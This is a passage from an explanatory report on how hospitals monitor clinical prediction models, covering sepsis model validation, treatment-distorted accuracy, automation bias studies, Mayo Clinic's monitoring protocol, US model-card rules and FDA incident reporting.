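The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Without that signal, it ranked patients no better than chance, though some of the drop may be because less information is available early in a stay. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lack of warning at two county emergency departments, where the median alert came zero minutes before sepsis.

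Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. In the Boston-area study that compared sepsis definitions, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. The AUROC didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

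According to Epic's figures, over 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study provided evidence that it performed poorly.

### Stable ranking, shifting calibration

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the German study by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, describes a sepsis model at Nürtingen whose calibration shifted while its AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 from 2018 to 2021.

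Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at Nürtingen, mainly among patients with higher predicted risks, and slightly for the sepsis model at Bad Oeynhausen. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect the difference arose because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge diagnosis codes, which change with coding practice, but kidney injury from laboratory values. If they are right, the shift may reflect changes in how outcomes were recorded more than changes in the patients.

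To see whether the shifts mattered, they calculated net benefit, which rewards true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If N is the number of patients and t is the predicted risk at which the model triggers an alert,

net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit did not change significantly, but this is weak reassurance about the extra alerts at Nürtingen. The sepsis model there triggered an alert at a predicted risk of 2.67%. At that threshold, one true alert offsets about 36 false ones in the net benefit formula. The alert rate rose by 53 per 1,000 patients from 2018 to 2021, which would lower net benefit by no more than missing one or two cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. The formula does not include the possibility that staff stop responding to alerts. Employees of Dedalus, the company that developed the models, led the study.

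### How treatment distorts the comparison

When Ruth's score reaches 41, her doctor may give her antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis. The hospital's records would then show a high score and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 as likely to have a cardiac arrest. Doctors treat those 100 only because the model flagged them, and the treatment prevents 40 arrests.

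| | Without the treatment | With the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among the 100 flagged patients | 50 | 10 |
| Arrests among the other 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 50% | 10% |
| Share of arrests that the model flagged | 83% | 50% |

If a model correctly predicted 60 arrests and its use prevented 40 of them, the ratio of observed to expected arrests would be 0.33. A team that looked only at this ratio might switch the model off even though it was preventing arrests.

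Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that were correct appeared about 65% lower than it really was.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, researchers count a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to do both can therefore help make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for version 2, but they note that sepsis rates did not rise after its launch and that the hospitals were already using version 1 alerts. Still, their comparison may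 slightly favour version 2, because only its alerts reached doctors during the study.

Retraining a model on data that its own alerts have changed can make its predictions worse. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with intensive care records, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). If an alert helps staff save a very ill patient, the record shows someone with severe warning signs who survived, and a retrained model may learn that those signs are less dangerous than they are.

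HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. Vaid and colleagues held the share of deaths it caught at 90%. Introducing one model can also make another less accurate. A model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the team built it after introducing a model for kidney injury.

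Retraining could therefore introduce a violation of domain logic that the original model did not have, like the asthma effect in the pneumonia data.

### When a harmful model looks better

A model can also harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital starts using a model to limit treatment to those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would benefit most no longer receive it.

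In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones are alive after six months. Under a new policy that withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, only 20 of them survive that long. Although 20 more patients die, the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

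Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each situation.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

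The cardiac arrest model belongs in the bottom row. Its AUROC would fall from 0.89 to 0.70 because the treatment worked. The table applies only when the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated both groups alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions exactly, but the example shows that a rising AUROC does not prove that a model is safe.

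Steady calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it leaves every patient's treatment unchanged or changes treatment only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

### Withheld alerts, causal correction and trials

The most direct remedy is to withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients and judge the model on those patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically, but it takes longer and is hard to justify ethically once doctors rely on the model. If the hospital with 200 patients a month withheld predictions for half of them, the z-score would take nine months to reach 3 instead of about five. Withholding predictions for only 5% would increase that to 90 months.

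Another option is to add treatment to the model as an input, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk for patients whose actual risk the treatment has lowered.

They propose estimating how many events the extra treatment prevented and adding those events back:

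corrected share of right alerts = observed share + (events prevented / alerts)

For the cardiac arrest model, this gives 10% + 40/100 = 50%, the true figure. But if the team wrongly estimated that treatment had prevented only 20 arrests, the corrected figure would be 30%. The method worked well in simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. No test can prove that the team has accounted for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes.

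Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. This measures whether the model helps patients, which accuracy figures can't do. But a trial takes much more work than a monthly report, and its result may not hold after the model or the treatment changes.

For routine monitoring, a hospital can compare periods after launch with one another. If doctors respond to alerts in the same way throughout, treatment should distort the model's measured accuracy by a similar amount in each period. The team needs to track how often doctors act on alerts, because a good model can appear to become less accurate when doctors trust it more and act on more of its alerts.

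### Average error and domain logic

Outcome monitoring mainly detects average error. Clinical knowledge often concerns how a patient's outcome would change if one fact about them were different, but a patient's record shows only what happened with the facts as they were. The pneumonia model would probably have passed an outcome check even for patients with asthma, because with the care they received, they did die less often than other pneumonia patients.

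Some violations do make the predictions for a group wrong, and subgroup analysis can reveal these much sooner than analyzing all patients together. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 200 patients each month have a disease that raises their risk of death to 30%, but the model predicts 10%. Among all 200 patients, the hospital would see 22 deaths a month instead of the predicted 20, and the z-score would take 41 months to pass 3. Among the patients with the disease, it would see three deaths a month instead of the predicted one, and the z-score would pass 3 in the third month.

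This works only if someone checks the right group. Wong and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate. These checks matter for fairness, but they would not separate out patients with asthma or, for the liver score, patients with cancer. To find violations of domain logic, a hospital should also check groups defined by disease and treatment, starting with any disease for which clinicians have already written a directional test.

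Groups with few cases can give absurd results. In the Boston-area study, the AUROC for patients admitted through obstetrics was 0.04 under one definition of sepsis and 0.80 under another. Each figure was based on a single case among 1,397 patients. Checking many groups also adds false alarms, as checking many inputs does.

Even in large groups, a poor result can have more than one explanation. If patients with one disease die more often than predicted, the model may be treating the disease as protective, or these patients may be sicker than their records show. A directional test on the disease can help distinguish these explanations without waiting for more deaths.

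## How clinicians and hospital committees notice and stop a faulty model

The checks described so far help only if someone notices the result and acts on it. Some faults get past every check, and hospitals then rely on clinicians to disregard a score that makes no sense. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do this by showing them deliberately wrong predictions.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong predictions

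The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large experiment that Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

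Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had biased the model so that it made systematic errors. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmap explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model.

| Cases | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
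| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians did 11 percentage points worse with the biased model than with no AI. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance. The true benefit could be as high as 7 points, but even then clinicians would have done worse than without AI. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, the researchers concluded that the heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise the biased models.

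Jabbour's figures combine many judgements, so they don't show how often clinicians rejected a particular wrong prediction. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to showing this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

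| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so the percentages may not apply to a real product. Readers who see errors that often might become more suspicious than they would with a model that rarely fails.

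Other studies show that the effect varies with the task and the people. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a 2026 pilot in which a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. They were classifying images in their own specialty, which probably made it easier to disagree with the advice.

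None of this research tests an absurd score. Researchers usually choose wrong advice that looks believable, because otherwise the task would be too easy. For instance, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes wrong recommendations designed to be plausible enough to need checking. Most doctors would presumably notice a BMI of 28,000, but few model faults are that obvious to the doctor who sees them, as QRISK2 and the liver score showed.

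### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It makes people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, so a hospital that trains staff to distrust the software loses some of its benefit.

People defer more to advice that is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. The outputs of clinical prediction models are hard to check. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again, but a doctor can't recalculate a patient's sepsis score. The doctor can only judge whether the patient looks as ill as the score suggests, and the model is supposed to be useful precisely when the patient looks less ill than that.

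Clinicians' stated trust in a model reveals little about how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but still relied on it.

Warning users about AI errors has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. But according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The clinicians' result matters more here because the students had no medical knowledge they could use to judge the advice.

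A "cognitive forcing" screen design, which makes users stop and think, may work better than a warning. For example, the screen can ask doctors for their own diagnosis before it displays the model's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* cites a 2021 study in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the screen included such a step. This would suit a radiologist reading one scan at a time better than it would suit a sepsis alert, which is meant to interrupt a doctor who may not have been thinking about sepsis.

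### When explanations help

Explanations seem to make AI advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews the clinical evidence and finds that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give the advice, but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment on how people use AI advice, shows that an overall measure of reliance can improve even when people don't reject wrong advice more often. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

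Suppose a model is right about 900 patients out of 1,000, and that adding explanations raises the share of correct advice doctors follow from 70% to 75% but lowers the share of wrong advice they override from 40% to 35%. Appropriate decisions rise from 670 to 710, while the errors doctors catch fall from 40 to 35. A hospital that evaluated the explanations by the number of appropriate decisions would adopt them and become slightly worse at noticing faults.

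The effect of an explanation depends on its format and on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. It also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and gave experts no significant benefit. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

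An explanation is probably most useful for catching faults when the doctor can check it against something else. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not whether the output is right. A list of the values behind Ruth's score would be easier to check. If it included a weight of 150 kg, her doctor could see at once that something was wrong. Such a list would not help with a fault like the liver score's, where every value was correct.

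### Why override logs are a weak signal

Record systems can log each time a clinician dismisses an alert. A high dismissal rate doesn't by itself show that a model is faulty, because doctors dismiss most alerts from a working model too, although they should dismiss more when it breaks.

Suppose a sepsis model triggers 700 alerts a month, 100 correct and 600 false, the ratio Tuttle and colleagues found in Boston. Doctors dismiss all the false alerts and 20 of the correct ones, so they override 89% of alerts. Then a laboratory code changes, and the model misses half the patients it used to catch. It now triggers 650 alerts, 50 of them correct. If doctors dismiss the 600 false alerts and 10 of the correct ones, the override rate rises to 94%. A busy month or a group of new doctors could cause a similar rise.

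Total dismissals have also fallen, from 620 to 610. The log doesn't include the 50 patients who should have had an alert and didn't. If the model stopped working altogether, there would be no dismissals.

Automation bias weakens the signal further, because when a clinician follows wrong advice, the log records an acceptance. In the nurses' pilot, a log would have shown half of the incorrect recommendations as successes.

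Overrides are more informative when someone has to review every case in full. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinical review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore reversed 58% of the cases that the software did not approve. They had to decide each request, whereas a doctor who closes a sepsis alert may only want to get back to the patient's chart.

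A hospital can make its override log more useful by asking clinicians for a short reason with each override and having someone read a sample of them. A reason such as "the patient isn't on this drug" points to a data fault, unlike "already treated".

### What safety leaders report

In 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people about errors by AI tools. Most of them led work on quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

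The survey is too small and too broad to give an error rate for prediction models. Nine per cent of 124 is about 11 people, and even if ECRI had picked respondents at random, the true figure could be from 5% to 15%. People who had seen a problem may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes, which draft notes from a recorded consultation (37%), and a wrong word in a draft note is much easier to spot than a wrong risk score. Decision support built into the record system (31%) and chatbots or assistants (31%) came next.

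It is more revealing that over a third of these people, who are responsible for safety, could not say whether they had seen an AI error in a year. This fits the experiments, in which many clinicians did not recognise wrong advice when it was shown to them.

### What a hospital needs in order to act

When a nurse complains about an alert or a control chart signals a problem, someone has to find the cause and decide whether the model stays on. Past failures suggest that a hospital should have five things in place beforehand.

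A hospital needs an inventory of its models that lists each one's version, its inputs and the wards that use it. If a laboratory plans to change a code, the hospital can use the inventory to find which models the change will affect. Models that come with the record system are easy to leave out because the hospital never bought them separately.

Each model also needs a named owner, and the owner needs a deputy to prevent lapses like the one with Oregon's flu vaccination reminder.

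Hospitals should set written thresholds for action before anything goes wrong. Otherwise the decision depends on who is looking at the chart and how much trouble it would be to stop the model.

The investigation should start with the data before turning to the model, because retraining is the wrong response to a broken data feed or a renamed code.

Finally, someone must have the authority to switch the model off, including at night and at weekends. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained, whereas TPP left its QRISK2 calculator on until the regulator stepped in. A model that only adds warnings is easy to stop, since doctors can work as they did before. The liver transplant score is much harder to stop, because surgeons would still need a way to decide who gets the next liver.

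Hospitals should take as much care in restarting a model as in stopping it. The owner can run the repaired model without displaying its scores, compare them with the scores from before the fault, and reset the control charts if the repair has changed the usual alert rate.

### Control Tower at Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how Mayo Clinic notices and stops a faulty model. Since 2018, Mayo Clinic has used a model called Control Tower at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. It predicts which inpatients need palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people. The model has 126 inputs and calculates about 80,000 scores a day.

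Four members of the data science team take month-long turns monitoring the model. The person who built it is not on the rota because their job is to retrain it if necessary. Every Monday and Thursday, whoever is on duty opens a web page that compares the last two weeks of scores and inputs with the training data. The page also shows the share of missing values for each input and the number of scores calculated each day. If nothing is wrong, the check takes 5 to 10 minutes.

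The team tells palliative care staff about problems using four colours.

| Colour | Meaning | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The model is working normally | Nothing |
| Green | A minor change, such as a new screen layout | Nothing |
| Yellow | Performance may be worse, for instance because scores are a day old | Use the model at their discretion |
| Red | A serious error, such as an input that is missing entirely | Stop using the model until the team has fixed it |

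The protocol defines in advance what counts as serious and what staff will be told. But a red alert only notifies staff and does not turn off the model, so it depends on everyone reading it.

The team's best find was a fault in the troponin input, which it discovered after noticing that the number of troponin tests reaching the model was gradually falling. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data, so results filed under that code were not reaching the model. The team linked the new code to the old input, which also shifted the model's scores. This is logged under July 2021, about when the monitoring page came into use and some three years after the model did, so the fault may have been there for a while.

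Nearly all of the 14 errors in a sample from the team's emails between 2019 and 2023 were technical breakdowns, such as a database that was slow to update overnight, an expired certificate or a failure after an Epic upgrade. Staff usually fixed these the same day, but repairs took up to a week while IT workers were on furlough during the pandemic.

Faust and colleagues report that thresholds were hard to set. One analyst might dismiss a 5% shift in an input that another would want to act on immediately, so the team discussed shifts by email. They considered fixed cut-offs but thought it impractical to define one for each of the 126 inputs. Limits on the dozen most important inputs would be a reasonable compromise.

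The programme never compares predictions with outcomes, which is its biggest gap. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so they can't tell whether the model's accuracy has changed. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which is a lot for a model that gives most patients a risk close to zero. Only outcome data could show whether patients' needs had also risen.

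The checks take 9 to 17 hours a year for one model. For 50 models they would take 430 to 870 hours, or up to about half of a full-time job, not counting time spent investigating problems. Because the checks happen only twice a week, a fault that began just after Thursday's check could affect four days of scores. The team was working on automatic emails to flag large shifts, which would let people check less often.

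Mayo Clinic is a large institution with its own data scientists, and this team was monitoring a model it had built. A small hospital using a vendor's model may have neither the staff nor access to the model's inputs. The account is good evidence that regular checks can find mapping faults, but it doesn't show that the checks improved patients' care.

### How many hospitals check their models

One survey found that 70% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and another found that 58.1% evaluated or monitored their models in 2024. Because the figures come from different surveys, the difference between them is not the share of hospitals with unmonitored models. "Evaluated or monitored" could also mean anything from Mayo's twice-weekly checks to a single accuracy report.

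In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to set up formal governance, monitor the quality of AI tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether the Joint Commission later requires any of it for accreditation.

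### What vendors must disclose

A hospital committee can only judge a vendor's model if it knows how the vendor built and tested it. For almost two years, US rules have required vendors to supply this information, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

The requirement came from HTI-1, a rule the US health department finalised in December 2023 (HHS, 2023). It applies to health record software certified by the department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but certified systems support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

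Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation performance, and maintenance plan. People often call the document that lists them a model card. Vendors have also had to manage the tool's risks.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop these requirements. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still abolishes the model card and the duty to manage risk (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The government published it on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect two months later (GAO,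 *Department of Health and Human Services*).

ONC proposed removing the model cards. It argued that clinicians rarely opened them, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not doctors on a ward.

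The objectors have the stronger argument. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to stop displaying the card there, but a committee still needs it, perhaps only twice, when it chooses a model and when something goes wrong. A committee that knew before launch that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis could have predicted that Epic's first model would do worse on a clinical definition. The FDA's device review is only a partial substitute for the card because it doesn't cover many of the prediction tools built into record systems.

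Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again with every update. Large health systems may get this information, but a small hospital probably has little leverage over the company that supplies its entire record system. Even a complete model card describes the model as the vendor tested it, so it would not have revealed Mayo's missing troponin results, which came from a change in the hospital's own laboratory codes.

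## Incident reports and what they miss

When a hospital finds a fault in a model, other hospitals that use the model need to know. In the United States, the main public way to tell them is the medical device report, which notifies the FDA of a death, serious injury or malfunction involving a device. The FDA receives over two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Very few concern clinical prediction models, whose typical faults fit the reporting rules poorly.

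### From the bedside to the database

Suppose Ruth's hospital uses a sepsis model that the FDA has authorised as a medical device. A fault in the software sends the model another patient's blood results, so Ruth's score stays low. Her doctor starts antibiotics six hours late, and she spends a week in intensive care.

Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that neither Ruth nor her doctor has a legal duty to report this. The hospital, however, must inform the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that the device may have contributed to a serious injury. If Ruth had died, it would have had to inform the FDA too. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if the fault needs urgent action to protect the public.

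Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, so if a nurse had noticed the wrong blood results in time, the hospital would not have had to report anything. The manufacturer must report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. But the manufacturer may never learn of the fault unless the hospital chooses to mention it. This matters because manufacturers submit almost 97% of all device reports, according to Price, while voluntary reporters submit 0.7%.

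According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a public report has fields for the device, its manufacturer, the type of event and the dates. It also has codes for the kind of problem. Most of the useful detail is in two free-text fields, one describing the event and the other giving the manufacturer's comments and follow-up.

These fields can contradict each other. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation, and the report lists the event type as "injury". But according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst's mistake was to blame, not the software. Anyone counting injuries by event type would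 still attribute this one to the software.

Almost a third of device reports reach the FDA late, and most of the late ones are more than six months overdue. Others are never filed individually. Until 2019 the FDA let some companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of separate reports. It announced an end to that programme but continued to allow summaries through undisclosed exemptions, according to a study in *The BMJ* described by Kenner (2026) in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. Of the summary reports, 38% listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly recorded several events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

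Those figures cover medical devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices, and the manufacturers of 552 of them are allowed to group certain malfunctions together in summary reports.

### MAUDE's planned replacement

The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace MAUDE and six other databases, which together cover products from vaccines to animal food. It scheduled MAUDE's move for May 2026 and promised to publish reports in real time.

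The old database, MAUDE, was still in use under its own name after that date, and the merger was unfinished. In late July the FDA's MAUDE search page still described monthly updates, and in August a news service published The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026).

Faster publication would help anyone looking for a new fault, but it would not add information that nobody entered. The move to AEMS could also make it harder to compare reports over time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns companies that AEMS will no longer support some adverse event codes, so a sudden fall in reports under one code may be due to the new system.

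### Studies of reports about AI devices

Researchers have to work out which MAUDE reports involve AI, because the database has no field for it. Australian researchers started from published lists of 508 devices, searched for reports made between January 2015 and October 2021, and checked that each reported device used machine learning. They found 266 reports about 25 devices. Two investigators read the reports independently and agreed on a main cause for each.

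| Main cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical failures | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured data with errors | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm produced a wrong or inaccurate result | 25 | 9% |
| Other device problems | 5 | 2% |
| Someone used the device wrongly or for the wrong purpose | 18 | 7% |

The researchers combined the first two rows and concluded that 82% of the events involved data entering the device. Most of these events were problems such as a scanner arm moving unexpectedly or a scan stopping halfway, so the figure is weaker support for checking a model's inputs than it appears. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports described damaged data reaching the algorithm, compared with 25 about the algorithm itself.

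Mistakes in use were less common but more often harmful. Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 events involving use, compared with 33 of the 248 involving the device. In five reports, people having a heart attack got a "normal sinus rhythm" result from a home heart monitor. The monitor could detect only irregular rhythms, so the result may have been correct, but at least one person delayed seeking help because of it.

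Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices to see whether such reports could reveal problems with AI. In 108 reports (25%), they judged that AI might have contributed to the problem described. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The four largest product categories in their breakdown contain 776 reports, or 82%, which doesn't support their statement, repeated by others, that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports.

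The reports also lack basic details. All 943 omit the location of the event, so nobody can use that field to see whether a cluster came from one hospital. The date of the event is missing from 32%, compared with 22% for devices in general. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor whose deaths, according to the reports, had no known connection with the device.

More recent work confirms that most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events involving only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. Ren and colleagues found reports in MAUDE for 52 of 903 devices. They combined these with safety notices from 18 European countries and classified each device's problems. They found software problems in 38 devices, problems with use in 31, and wrong or unexpected output in 26. For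 18 devices, at least one report or notice had too little information to identify the problem.

Clinical prediction models hardly appear in incident reports. None of the device types in the Australian analysis was a risk score like the one for sepsis. The closest were insulin-dosing software, with five reports, and a contraceptive app that predicts ovulation, with one. In the data from Babic and colleagues, seven of the 943 reports, all of them malfunctions, fall under QAQ, the FDA's product code for software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Broader categories, such as patient monitors, may include a few more prediction models, but the total would still be small.

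### What Reuters found in 2026

A Reuters investigation brought these reports to wider attention (full text in Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have nothing to do with AI, since a scanner with an AI feature can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a broken cable.

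The most serious cases involved the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its makers added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least 10 people suffered injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed.

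Acclarent, the company they sued, denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The reports can't establish whether the AI caused any injuries. The FDA warns in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that establishing a cause is especially hard if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

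There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents, but it declined to fully explain each one. If Medtronic is right, a count of these reports would overstate the algorithm's errors sixteenfold. The public cannot check this, because Medtronic investigated its own device.

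A shorter report from June 2025 alleged the problem most like an implausible output from a prediction model. According to the report, Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, labelled structures as the wrong body parts. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked for any action. The report mentioned no harm to a patient.

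None of these three products is a clinical prediction model as defined here, and their output is easier to check than a risk score. A sonographer can tell at once when one body part is labeled as another.

### Why an implausible prediction seldom becomes a report

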